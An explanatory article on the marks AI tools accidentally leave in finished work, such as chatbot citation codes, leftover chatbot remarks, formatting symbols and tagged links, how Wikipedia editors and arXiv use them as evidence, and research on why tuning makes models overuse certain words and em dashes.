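# Accidental traces left by AI tools, and whether to preserve them

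## What counts as an accidental trace of AI use?

Text, pictures and software made with artificial intelligence (AI) often carry marks of how they were produced. Toolmakers and writers add some of these marks on purpose, such as a line that credits a chatbot. Others are by-products, such as code meant for the chatbot's screen, a remark to the person using it, or frequent use of certain words. An accidental trace is a feature of a finished work that reveals AI involvement though nobody put it there for that purpose. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, readers have used such traces to find undeclared AI text in academic journals and on Wikipedia. But the traces also look like typing errors, so careful people delete them.

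Suppose a town council publishes a report on its libraries. One sentence ends "visits rose by a tenth in 2025 turn0search3". Two pages later, a paragraph ends with "Would you like me to shorten this section?" The conclusion calls one branch's reopening "a pivotal moment" in "an evolving landscape" and says it "underscores the importance" of reading.

A code such as turn0search3 is close to conclusive evidence of AI use, since nobody types it by accident. Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing*, a field guide to undeclared chatbot text, lists codes of this form. Its volunteer editors first saw them in February 2025 in text pasted from ChatGPT, at points where the original answer had linked to a website. About the only innocent explanation is that the writer is quoting the code, as the guide does.

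The stray question is nearly as strong a sign, but its context needs checking, because a human editor might put the same question to an author in a margin note that the printer then sets by mistake. Glynn (2024), in *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*, searched journals and conference papers for typical chatbot remarks, read every hit by hand, and discarded those where the context explained the wording.

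The stock phrases (wording that AI systems use far more often than human writers do) are only suggestive. Chatbots learned to write from human prose, including Wikipedia, so a council officer who likes the word "pivotal" could have written that conclusion without AI. Several such phrases together strengthen the suspicion of AI use but don't confirm it.

Even the code doesn't show how much the officer used a chatbot. The officer may have asked it for one figure, pasted one sentence and written the other forty pages alone.

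### Models, interfaces and agents

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Because it produces likely continuations, it can write a fluent statement that is false or cite an article that does not exist. Engineers call this hallucination. Glynn prefers not to say that such programs "know" anything, and thinks hallucination will persist for as long as companies train models to predict the next word.

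Companies also train models to hold a conversation, and much leftover material comes from this. A leftover remark is a sentence the chatbot addressed to its user, or a button label, copied into the finished work. For example, a published paper on lithium batteries opened with "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". The journal eventually retracted the paper.

A chatbot interface is the app or web page where a user converses with a model. The model outputs plain characters, and the interface converts some of them into formatting. Under a set of conventions called Markdown, for example, asterisks become bold type and hash signs become headings. For a citation, the model writes a short code and the interface shows a link in its place. A scaffolding token is a code like this, which a model writes for its own interface and readers were never meant to see. ("Token" has a looser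 meaning here than in the account of prediction.) If the text leaves the app without being converted, it still contains the raw code.

An AI agent is a model that can take actions as well as answer questions. It can open files, run programs, look at the results and continue working. GitHub (2026), the Microsoft-owned host for software projects, describes a mode for its assistant Copilot in which agents approve their own actions, retry after errors and work until the task is finished. A chatbot user has the text on screen before pasting it, but an agent can write traces directly into a project while nobody is watching.

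### Who intended the mark, and who can remove it?

The marks can usefully be sorted by whether anyone intended them as evidence of origin and by who can remove them. Both distinctions apply equally to by-products and to deliberate kinds of provenance (the record of where a work came from and how it was made).

Four kinds of deliberate trace are relevant here. An attribution trailer is a line naming a contributor at the end of a commit message, which describes one recorded change in a software project's history. A watermark is a signal that a toolmaker builds into the content itself for a detector to find. Signed metadata is provenance information attached to a file and protected by a cryptographic signature, as in the C2PA standard. Disclosure is a plain statement by a person or organisation that AI was used.

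| Mark | Did anyone intend it as evidence of origin? | Who can remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding token | No; the model wrote it for the interface | Anyone who edits the text; the toolmaker, by repairing the interface |
| Leftover remark | No; the chatbot addressed it to the user | Anyone who edits the text |
| Formatting quirk | No | Anyone who edits the text; the user, by instruction; the toolmaker, by training |
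| Stock phrase | No | A writer willing to rephrase; the toolmaker, by training |
| Attribution trailer | Yes, though sometimes only the toolmaker did | The developer, easily before the commit and with more trouble afterwards |
| Watermark | Yes, the toolmaker | The toolmaker, by leaving it out; others can only try to damage it |
| Signed metadata | Yes, the toolmaker or publisher | Anyone who makes a copy without it |
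| Disclosure | Yes, the writer or publisher | Whoever controls the published text |

Anyone who notices an accidental trace can remove it. This is a weakness, but it also makes the more blatant traces useful as evidence. A scaffolding token survives in a published report only if nobody who handled the text noticed it or cared, so it is evidence about the care people took as well as about the tool. A watermark that can survive careful editing provides no evidence about that care.

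Stock phrases and formatting quirks are less helpful in this respect, since a diligent editor may see nothing wrong with them. Toolmakers largely control them. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would now obey users who told it to avoid em dashes, which made one of the best-known signs of chatbot prose optional. Toolmakers are also best placed to notice these habits. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company checked its chatbot's verbal tics after launching GPT-5.1 and found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, increases that someone reading a single conversation would not have noticed.

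It can be hard to tell from outside whether a trace was intended. Rumi Technologies studied ChatGPT's output and found that two OpenAI models scattered the narrow no-break space, an unusual character that looks like an ordinary space, through longer texts. Rumi took the characters for a watermark, while OpenAI replied that they were a quirk of training, according to Aragon Research's *Unseen Marks*. *Unseen Marks* counts their systematic placement against OpenAI's explanation, but that argument is weak because a habit picked up in training would be systematic too. If OpenAI is right, the spaces are accidental traces rather than a watermark, but the text would look the same either way.

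Toolmakers also add some marks on purpose, without the user noticing. In spring 2026 Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, began adding a line to users' commits that credited Copilot as co-author. The Decoder's *Microsoft caught sneaking "Co-Authored-by Copilot" into VS Code commits* reports that the line did not show in the commit message window and appeared even for people who had switched the AI features off. Some of the commits contained no AI work, as Rudra (2026) points out in *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot*. After an outcry, the Microsoft developer responsible admitted the mistake, and the company turned the default off again.

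On the grid, this credit line counts as intended because the toolmaker meant it as a statement of origin. But the person named on the commit had not agreed to it, and it sometimes appeared on commits that Copilot had not touched. So a deliberate mark need not be more reliable than an accidental one. It is hard to see how turn0search3 could get into a document that no chatbot had touched.

A milder trace is the tag "utm_source=chatgpt.com", which ChatGPT adds to links in its answers so that website owners can count the visitors it sends them, according to OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers FAQ*. A user who copies such a link into a footnote usually copies the tag as well. OpenAI adds the tag deliberately to measure traffic, but its appearance in a footnote is accidental. The tag shows only that somebody found the page through ChatGPT. That person may then have read the whole page and written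 the article without AI.

### Use, checking and quality

People who find a trace tend to conclude that someone used an AI tool, that nobody checked the result, and that the work is bad, but each of these conclusions needs its own evidence.

Examples of careful AI use are easy to find. Avasthi (2026), a researcher who writes about scientific publishing, opened a blog post by disclosing that she had vented her grievances to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and used it to organise them. She then argued with the draft and revised it where she disagreed. A reader who believes the disclosure learns that AI shaped the text and that a person reviewed it.

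A leftover remark supports the first two conclusions, that the authors used AI and that they did not check its output. The rules of arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, rest on this evidence. In May 2026 arXiv clarified its penalties. Authors are responsible for everything in a paper, however they produced it. If a submission contains incontrovertible evidence that they did not check an LLM's output, arXiv bans them for a year and then accepts their papers only after a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them (reproduced in FlowingData, 2026). arXiv does not penalize AI use itself. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described the threshold as "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation" (quoted in CERN Courier, 2026).

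The arXiv statement includes two sample remarks, which the technology news site 404 Media reprints. In one, the chatbot offers to change a 200-word summary it has just written. In the other, it explains that the data in a table are only illustrative and that the user should fill in the real numbers. Both show that nobody read the passage properly, but the second is much stronger evidence of poor quality, because the table's numbers are invented while the summary may be accurate. arXiv holds that either remark makes the whole paper untrustworthy. This is a sensible rule for volunteer moderators, who cannot redo every experiment, but it is only a presumption about the science, and a paper with an unread sentence can still contain a sound theorem.

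Invented references come closest to supporting all three conclusions together, since a citation of a non-existent article is a defect in its own right. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. They were especially common in manuscripts whose language showed signs of AI-assisted writing, but this overall pattern doesn't prove that any particular author used AI. Odd references also had human causes before chatbots. According to Wikipedia, a flaw in its editing software led many editors to insert irrelevant medical articles by mistake between 2018 and 2023. In one case, a paper on rat livers was cited to support a list of Disney television films.

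Checking can also fail. The American filmmaker Steven Rosenbaum noted which claims in one of his books came from AI and, by his own account, sent them to a fact-checker. In May 2026 he acknowledged that the book still contained false and misattributed quotations that AI tools had made up.

People confuse the three partly because evidence of AI use is easier to get than evidence of quality, which makes it tempting to substitute the first for the second. Wiki Education, an organisation that brings Wikipedia writing into university courses, ran 3,078 new articles from its programmes through a commercial AI detector, as its staff recount in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. The detector flagged 178. About half of the staff then spent a month checking whether those 178 were accurate.

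Whether AI use itself matters, or only a failure to check the output, also depends on whose rules apply. Most large academic publishers require authors to declare AI use, so an undeclared AI-written paragraph breaks their rules even if it contains no errors. Since March 2026 English Wikipedia has barred editors from using LLMs to write or rewrite articles, apart from some copyediting and translation, so proof of such use is enough to show a breach. Its fast-deletion rule is narrower and lets administrators skip the usual week of discussion for articles that are obviously machine-made and unchecked, as heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* explains.

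### Whether to keep the traces

Wikipedia's guide warns editors not to treat the signs as the problem itself. It says excess bold type and broken codes are easy to fix, but fixing them can make deeper faults harder to detect. In the council's report, for example, an officer who deleted the stray code without checking the library figures would leave an unverified figure in place and make it harder to spot. Deleting the code after checking the figures would be ordinary proofreading.

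Writers have to decide what they owe readers after removing a trace, and whether to replace it with a disclosure. After publication, publishers can leave an embarrassing remark in place, remove it with a notice, or make a silent correction, which changes the work without notifying readers. Toolmakers could prevent most traces, but would then have to decide whether to replace them with a deliberate record. Investigators, including journal editors, journalists and Wikipedia volunteers, have the clearest interest in preserving traces. But the code that exposes a fabricated paper would also expose a researcher who asked a chatbot for help with English and read every line afterwards.

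## How do chatbot codes and remarks end up in finished documents?

The library report contains "turn0search3" because the council officer copied a version of the text in which the code had not yet become a link. The officer's ChatGPT window showed an ordinary link in its place.

OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for companies that build products on its models, describes how a model can cite its sources. When a model searches the web or a user's files, the search software returns results with a label on each, such as turn0file1. The company building the product instructs the model to put a marker after any statement based on a result. The marker consists of an opening character, the word "cite", a separating character, the label and a closing character. A program then scans the model's answer for markers, looks up each label in the list of results, and either replaces the marker with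 a link or deletes it. With this method, the model doesn't have to write out long web addresses, and the program can catch a label that isn't on the list.

The special characters come from the Private Use Area, a range of code numbers that Unicode, the international standard for text characters, leaves blank for companies to use. Most fonts have no symbols for them. If the replacement fails and the next program drops the special characters, the letters and numbers between them remain, as in `citeturn0search2`.

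Copying is a common way to miss the step that replaces codes with links. Munzer's *Sources urls don't show up when copying the answer from ChatGPT* describes a test on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. When asked for recent news about the pyramids, ChatGPT gives an answer with working links. If the user copies the answer with the copy button and pastes it, each link becomes a number, a dagger and the word "source" in thick black brackets, with no web address. Tools that save whole conversations had a similar problem, and in September 2024 evianzhow (2024), in *Failed to export links within the answers*, reported one that lost the links. An officer who proofread the answer in the ChatGPT window would therefore have found nothing wrong with it. The code appears only after pasting, so catching it means proofreading again in the report.

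### Reading the codes

The council's string follows OpenAI's scheme, in which the number after "turn" counts the model's uses of a search tool, starting from zero, and the last number identifies one result. So turn0search3 is the fourth result of the first search. A developer working with GPT-5 posted `citeturn1view0turn4view0` in the thread *Unexpected citation markers appearing in text output when using File Search*. By the same scheme, this string cites results from the second and fifth uses of a tool. ("View" presumably means a page that the tool had opened.) Wikipedia editors have also found versions with "news", "image" and "file". "File" suggests that the chatbot was working from a document the user had supplied, which a writer might not want to reveal.

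The code points to a list of results from one conversation and doesn't contain the source itself. Readers of the report can't see that list. The officer could still reopen the conversation and restore the link, but anyone else can tell only that a chatbot looked something up, not what it was.

Other strings did the same job in other products or at other times. Wikipedia's editors collected most of those below from articles and drafts.

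| String | Product and period | What it stood for |
|---|---|---|
| `25†source`, in thick brackets | OpenAI's older Assistants interface for developers; ChatGPT with GPT-4o | A passage in a file or web page |
| `citeturn0search0` | ChatGPT since February 2025; OpenAI's developer interface, still in August 2026 | A search result |
| `contentReference`, `oaicite` | ChatGPT; present in a US government health report by May 2025 | A link to a source |
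| `oai_citation` | ChatGPT | A link, often with the address still attached |
| `attributableIndex` | ChatGPT | Apparently a pointer from a sentence to its source |
| `Wikipedia+1` | ChatGPT | The label on a link, apparently with a count of further sources |
| `web:1`, `attached_file:1`, in square brackets | Probably Perplexity, an AI search engine, since autumn 2025 | A web page or an uploaded file |
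| `grok-card` | Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI | A citation card |

The full form of the "oaicite" code looks like `:contentReference[oaicite:16]{index=16}`. Its name, label in square brackets and number in braces follow a pattern that some Markdown software uses for custom page elements. "Oaicite" is presumably short for "OpenAI citation". Like turn0search3, the code doesn't include a web address. The `oai_citation` form is more useful because the website's name and often the complete link follow it, so readers can check whether the page exists and supports the sentence.

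The dagger codes puzzled developers at first. In *What are 【N†source】in OpenAI's Assistant API response?*, one asked what the number 25 could mean when the uploaded document had only two pages. OpenAI's reference page for that interface, *Messages*, partly explains the codes. Each message comes with a list of annotations giving the position of every code and the file it refers to, and the developer's own program has to replace the codes. But several developers reported that the list arrived empty, so they had nothing to replace the codes with and deleted them instead. One posted a fix that deleted everything in the answer from the first black bracket onward.

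### Leaks without any copying

A code can also appear on ChatGPT's own screen. In *Citation markers are added as code, in code examples*, a user complains of an "oaicite" marker in the middle of a database query that ChatGPT had written. The likely explanation is that the software doesn't convert markers placed inside program code. OpenAI's guide for developers warns that markers won't display correctly there, or inside bold type or italics.

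It can be hard to tell whether the model or the software is at fault. In August 2026 a developer using GPT-5.5 reported, in *Streamed web_search citations leaking citation markers into text output*, that codes were reaching customers, most visibly when one marker cited several sources. Another user replied that the model had caused the problem by repeating the separating character where it should have closed the marker. The developer accepted this explanation, but I doubt it was right.

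OpenAI's guide specifies exactly that form for citing several sources at once, with the separating character between the labels. The correct citation data was also arriving intact alongside the stray codes, which suggests that OpenAI's software had recognised the markers but failed to delete them.

The conversion also requires the model and the software to use the same characters. According to a contributor to *File Citations bug in file_search citations using gpt-5.5*, OpenAI has changed those characters several times, sometimes along with a new model. With any mismatch, users would see raw codes until someone fixed it.

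These leaks mean that a code could come from more products. OpenAI recommends its markers to outside developers, so turn0search3 in a document could have come from another company's research assistant, without the officer knowing that it ran on an OpenAI model.

### Remarks, labels and blanks

Software can recognise a citation code much more easily than a leftover remark, because a chatbot's answer presents both the requested draft and its remarks about the draft as ordinary paragraphs. The copy button copies both.

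Some traces are button labels, which the model never wrote. In 2023 ChatGPT showed a button marked "Regenerate response" under its answers, and users who selected a whole answer with the mouse could copy the label too. The phrase ended up in journal articles. OpenAI later changed the button, so the label usually means the text dates from the chatbot's first year or so.

Chatbots learn in training to use openings such as "Certainly, here is" and to close with offers of further help. Companies train them on sample conversations and on people's ratings of replies, and a reply that acknowledges the request and offers a next step tends to seem helpful. The offer can also appear in the middle of a document, where a hurried writer might miss it. In a Wikipedia draft about the company CureMD, a question asking if the user wanted help submitting the article appeared between the "References" heading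 and the footnotes.

Knowledge-cutoff warnings appear because companies train models to mention the date their training text ends when a question might depend on later events. Wikipedia's article on the Chester Mental Health Center once said that the writer had no specific information as of a "last knowledge update in January 2022". Such a date helps to identify the model and shows how old its information was. Chatbots that can search the web produce a newer version of the warning, in which details are "limited in the provided search results". Wikipedia's editors warn that a guess often follows. When a search finds nothing about someone's private life, for instance, the chatbot may write, without any source, that the person prefers to keep it private.

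Refusals ("As an AI language model, I can't...") appear when a user asks a model for something its developer has trained it to decline, or something it can't do, such as adding text directly to Wikipedia. They have become rare as companies have changed their models.

Chatbots also write templates with blanks, which users sometimes leave unfilled. Someone posted a letter on Wikipedia expressing deep concern about misinformation in the article on "[Entertainer's Name]". A citation in an article about a Russian politician had `INSERT_SOURCE_URL_30` for its web address and `SOURCE_PUBLISHER` for its publisher. A blank citation is worse than a stray pleasantry because it shows that someone published the preceding sentence without a source.

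Some newcomers' drafts on Wikipedia are already marked as declined when they are submitted. The chatbot supplies the code for sending a draft to reviewers but includes the letter "d", which stands for "declined". The newcomer then asks at the help desk why a reviewer declined the draft without giving a reason.

### Formatting symbols, link tags and odd spaces

Markdown symbols reach documents in much the same way as citation codes. Companies give chatbots standing instructions, called a system prompt, and in its published November 2024 prompt for Claude Sonnet 3.5, Anthropic told the model to use Markdown for headings, emphasis and lists. The copy button often delivers the raw symbols. One Mac user explains in *Copy-pasting FROM chatgpt on a mac to avoid markdown-style no longer possible* that selecting the text by hand used to avoid them. But selecting by hand can remove line breaks, so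 that a numbered list collapses into a single paragraph with the numbers still in it.

The traces also depend on where the text is pasted. Wikipedia has its own formatting language, in which a hash sign starts a numbered item rather than a heading, as in Markdown. When someone pasted a chatbot's article about the French village of Villers-Chief, the headings "Geography", "History" and "Administration" became entries in numbered lists. Many programmers and technical writers use Markdown every day, so Wikipedia's editors count its symbols alone as weak evidence of chatbot use. They give much more weight to Markdown mixed with faulty Wikipedia code, especially inside the three backticks that chatbots use to mark a block of code.

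Some of the faulty code comes from the chatbot's copy button rather than the model. In *ChatGPT's "Copy" button corrupts MediaWiki tables*, a user who got a broken table asked ChatGPT to save the same table to a downloadable file. The file was correct, and only the copied version was damaged. This is one person's test, but it makes the right comparison, so a broken table on Wikipedia may be weak evidence of how well the model knows Wikipedia's code.

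The tag "utm_source=chatgpt.com" is a "utm" label, a kind that website owners have long put at the ends of links to count visitors. These labels usually don't change the page that opens. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Updates To Improve Tracking In Analytics With More UTM Parameters* (2025) reports that in June 2025 OpenAI also began tagging the links under "More" in ChatGPT, so the number of tagged links could have jumped that month even if nobody used ChatGPT more. Microsoft's Copilot may add its own version of the tag and Grok uses "referrer=grok.com", while Gemini and Claude tag links less often.

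Wikipedia keeps every past version of an article, so its editors can check whether someone only added a tagged reference to an older paragraph. Most other publications don't show readers past versions.

The narrow no-break spaces that Rumi Technologies took for a watermark came from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. According to Aragon Research, OpenAI blamed a "quirk" of "large-scale reinforcement learning", which is training by trial and reward and can strengthen habits that nobody asked for. The position of the spaces supports this explanation, because a hidden signal would have no particular reason to follow typesetting rules. In a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, *New ChatGPT Models Seem to Leave Watermarks on Text*, one commenter pointed out that Rumi's examples fell where a careful typesetter might put such a space to keep two parts on one line, as in "FY 2025" or "$8.7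 billion".

A user replying to Patrik on OpenAI's developer forum later found the spaces in output from GPT-5's chat model too, and avoided them by telling it not to use the character. A watermark that users could turn off by asking would work poorly, so OpenAI's explanation is more likely. The spaces are still a clue, since hardly any keyboards have a key for them, but professional typesetters also use them and most readers will never see them.

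### The field guide kept by Wikipedia's editors

WikiProject AI Cleanup, a volunteer group on the English Wikipedia, wrote *Signs of AI writing*, an advice page that has no force as policy. Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026) traces the group to December 2023, when editors chatting on Discord noticed the same phrases in several strange articles. Le Fil IA's article is a machine-written summary of an *IEEE Spectrum* interview with Ellia Lebleu, one of the founders, and the site published it without a human reading it first. However, the date fits The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors*, which also puts the start of the group's work in late 2023.

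The editors compiled the list from cases, and most entries link to the edit in which the example appeared. Some also cite research on chatbot vocabulary. An earlier version, which FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) reproduces, described patterns seen in "many thousands of instances" of AI text on the site. This method is good at finding what AI-made articles have in common, but less good at showing how rarely human writers do the same things, because the editors drew their examples from text they already took to be AI-made. As a firm check, they rule out AI for anything written before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, however suspicious it looks.

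Citation codes and tagged links are the clearest signs on the list. Several dead links in a new article are also strong evidence if no web archive ever stored the pages, since real pages usually leave some record. The check digit in book numbers exposes many invented ones. Article identifiers need more care, because a chatbot can attach a real identifier to an article that doesn't exist. In the editors' example, ChatGPT credited a 1967 paper on Ohm's law to an engineer who had died more than thirty years earlier.

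The editors also list unreliable signs of chatbot use. Perfect grammar, formal prose and missing sources are common in human writing, and most of the at least half a million Wikipedia articles marked as needing citations are older than chatbots. Curly quotation marks are typical of ChatGPT, but Microsoft Word and Apple's devices produce them too. When the evidence is unclear, the editors suggest asking the person how a mistake happened, since someone who can explain it and supply the right link probably made an ordinary human error.

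Signs go out of date when companies change their products. The version of the guide that The Decoder summarised included summaries at the ends of sections and frequent use of words like "moreover" and "furthermore". The 2026 version lists section summaries under "historical indicators", along with refusals and answers that stop mid-sentence, and lists transition words alone among the signs that don't work. Answers used to break off because ChatGPT had a length limit and the user had to press a button to continue. According to Le Fil IA, the group had shifted its attention by 2025 from set phrases to sentence patterns, and it also looks at behaviour, such as one account producing five articles of several thousand words in five minutes.

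An outdated sign can still help find old text that nobody has checked. Exact strings are the easiest to use because software can search for them, and the guide includes ready-made searches for Wikipedia. The main search for citation codes looks for "turn0" followed by "search", "image", "news" or "file". Under OpenAI's numbering, "turn0" marks only a model's first use of a tool, so the search would miss an article whose only surviving code was turn1search0.

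## Why do AI systems write in recognisable ways?

The model itself, rather than a faulty interface, produced the library report's statement that a reopening "underscores the importance" of reading. It probably produced the same phrase for many other people that day. Such habits develop during training, and the way the software picks words then strengthens them.

Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of human writing. The result, called a base model, roughly reproduces the frequencies of its source text. If one writer in a thousand would put "underscores" in a summary, the base model has about the same chance of using it. Developers then train the model on sample conversations (instruction tuning) and on ratings, for which people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Usually a second program learns to predict the raters' choices and scores new answers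 in their place. Training a model towards high scores in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

A slight preference among raters can make a model greatly overuse a word. Suppose the base model uses "underscores" in 1 of every 1,000 summaries, and raters who compare two otherwise identical summaries pick the one with the word 52.4% of the time. The odds of picking it are 52.4 to 47.6, or about 1.10, and the scoring program gives it a score higher by the logarithm of those odds. In the standard theory, tuning multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β), where β is a setting the developer chooses to control how firmly training holds the model to its original behaviour. The odds of the word appearing therefore grow by a factor of 1.10^(1/β).

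| β | Odds multiplied by | Summaries with "underscores", per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.04 | 11 | 11 |
| 0.02 | 122 | 109 |

Real training stops short of this theoretical end point, and real scores are noisy, so the table is only an illustration. But it shows that no rater has to like the word much, or even notice it.

The way software picks each word can also strengthen a model's habits. Suppose the model gives "underscores" a 40% chance at some point and gives "shows", "stresses" and "confirms" 20% each. Software often makes the most likely words even more likely before choosing. One ordinary setting squares the chances and rescales them to total 100%, which raises "underscores" to 57%, and a program that always took the most likely word would use it every time. Human writers have favourite words too, but these vary from person to person, while everyone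 who uses a given chatbot gets the same ones. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) counted the phrase "one of the most" 2,787 times in its large collection of model-written text and 870 times in its human-written collection.

### The case of "delve"

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, looked for words that ChatGPT overuses. They counted words in 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and found about 7,300 that had become significantly more common between 2020 and 2024. Some had risen for obvious reasons, such as "omicron", so they picked out 50 that had not. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 write nearly 10,000 abstracts for papers from 2020, and kept the 21 words that were more common in its abstracts than in the originals. Among these, "delves" had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words in PubMed, and "underscores"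 from 4.5 to 45.2.

Juzek and Ward looked for the cause of ChatGPT's overuse of 21 words. The words were far rarer in Wikipedia, news text and other scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's output, so the model was probably not just copying its training data. A popular theory held that "delve" came from raters in countries such as Nigeria, where people supposedly use it more. Juzek and Ward found no evidence for this in samples of regional English, but their test was too small to rule it out. Most of the samples had only about a million words, and a word as rare as "delve" might appear in one of them once or not at all.

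In their first experiment with raters, they asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the 21 words, and found no significant preference overall. Abstracts that opened with "delve" did significantly worse than the rest, perhaps because participants had already heard that it was a chatbot word.

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, the base model and the tuned one, the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 and had each write the rest. The tuned version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, against 0.6 for the base version, and "underscore" 124.9 times against 4.3. The tuned version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and 813 of those were also more common than in the real second halves. This is strong evidence that the overuse arises during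 tuning, at least for Llama.

To test whether human ratings could explain why tuning boosts certain words, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries in Africa, Asia and elsewhere where English is widely used, since AI companies often hire raters there. Each participant compared pairs of abstracts of similar length and content, one with many of the boosted words and one with few. Juzek and Ward had already removed abstracts containing "delve" and other notorious words. After they discarded careless responses, 4,039 ratings remained, and 52.4% of these favoured the abstract with more of the boosted words.

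The 52.4% figure also appears in the worked example above, but there it applies to one word and here to a whole cluster. The pairs may also have differed in sentence patterns that nobody controlled for, so I'd treat it as a rough size for the effect. It does at least show that raters can have a preference too small for them to notice. It isn't clear why raters lean this way, but Juzek and Ward suggest that people skimming unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality.

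### Habits of grammar

Chatbots also have habits that a reader would struggle to name. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models roughly the first 500 words of each of 12,000 human texts, from academic articles to television scripts, and asked for 500 more in the same style. They compared the results with what the human author wrote next, using 66 grammatical and stylistic features that linguists have long used to tell genres apart.

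GPT-4o used present participial clauses, such as "drawing new readers" in "The branch reopened in May, drawing new readers", at 5.3 times the human rate. It used nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", 2.1 times as often as people did. "Camaraderie" appeared at 162 times the human rate and "tapestry" at 155 times. "Tapestry" was in 23% of the texts GPT-4o wrote for the study.

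The two base versions of Llama 3 stayed close to the human rates, but their tuned versions did not. Making a model larger did not bring it closer to those rates. Reinhart and colleagues therefore attributed the difference to tuning, as Juzek and Ward did using a different method and different features. Reinhart's team could not say which part of tuning was responsible, because companies don't publish the details and OpenAI has released no base version of GPT-4o to compare.

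The same tendencies appear when a model only edits. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that when people asked for minimal edits to their essays, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56% and increased adjectives by 40 to 87%. People revising essays themselves typically changed their use of any part of speech by less than 5%. If the council officer wrote the libraries chapter unaided and then asked a chatbot to tidy it, the chapter could still sound like a chatbot's.

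### Where the goblins came from

Outside researchers have to infer what happened in training, but in April 2026 OpenAI published its own explanation of why its models had begun to mention goblins more often, a rise it first noticed after launching GPT-5.1.

At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities. One, "Nerdy", was instructed to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI's staff then compared pairs of answers to the same training task, one with creature words and one without. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style unintentionally gave higher scores to the answers with creature words.

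The company applied that reward only to the Nerdy personality, but the goblins spread. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI's explanation is that the habit carried over between settings, and that developers then reused some of the model's own answers as training examples, which taught it the habit again. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had multiplied too. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

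OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and still had the habit, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to limit mentions of goblins. This case is the clearest evidence available that a small bias in scoring can become a habit across a whole product, because OpenAI could inspect the scores. But OpenAI designed the reward for a personality, so the case is weak evidence of what ordinary raters like.

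### Dashes, bold type and lists

Among formatting habits, the em dash has the best measurements. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked twelve models for essays on everyday topics, first with no restriction and then with an instruction to write plain paragraphs without Markdown. These are some of the results, per 1,000 words:

| Writer | Em dashes | Em dashes when told to avoid Markdown | Headings, list items and bold type |
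|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 | 6.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 | 1.47 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 | 5.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eight published human essays | 3.23 | – | – |

The human essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so plenty of people use more dashes than any of these models. Eight essays are also a small baseline.

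Explanations differ for why models use em dashes. Freeburg argues that models learn from Markdown, where dashes mark boundaries, and that they keep using em dashes when told to avoid formatting because the em dash is also ordinary punctuation. The evidence for a tendency in the training data is that a base version of Llama used four em dashes in 8,186 words. That is 0.49 per 1,000 words, near the bottom of the human range, which hardly looks like a predisposition. Freeburg also concedes that the theory is hard to test, because any model's low use of dashes can be attributed to tuning.

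In *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, Goedecke suggests that the cause is old books in the training data. GPT-3.5 hardly used em-dashes, and GPT-4o used about ten times as many. In between, AI companies had begun scanning printed books, many of them probably from the decades around 1900, when dashes were more common. Goedecke calls this explanation largely speculation, and the figures he quotes suggest that it is incomplete. They show dashes peaking around 1860 at about 3.5 per 1,000 words. GPT-4.1 uses them at three times that rate, so even training only on Victorian prose would not fully explain its use.

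Present evidence suggests that tuning determines how often a model uses em dashes, whatever the old books in its training data contributed. According to 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*, Altman told a podcast host that OpenAI had added more em dashes because users liked them, and that there were now too many. Llama's lack of em dashes also fits this explanation, since Meta trained it on a similar web.

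The table gives combined counts of headings, lists and bold type, and models differ just as widely in these. Juzek and Ward cite earlier work which found that slight differences in raters' taste for bold type or emoji led to substantial differences in what models produced. The evidence for other supposed signs comes mostly from experience. Wikipedia's editors list title-case headings, emoji and list items that open with a bold label, based on cases they have collected, but Freeburg's counts don't separate bold labels from other bold type and don't cover emoji or capital letters. The editors may well be right, but this evidence doesn't show how much more often chatbots do these things than people.

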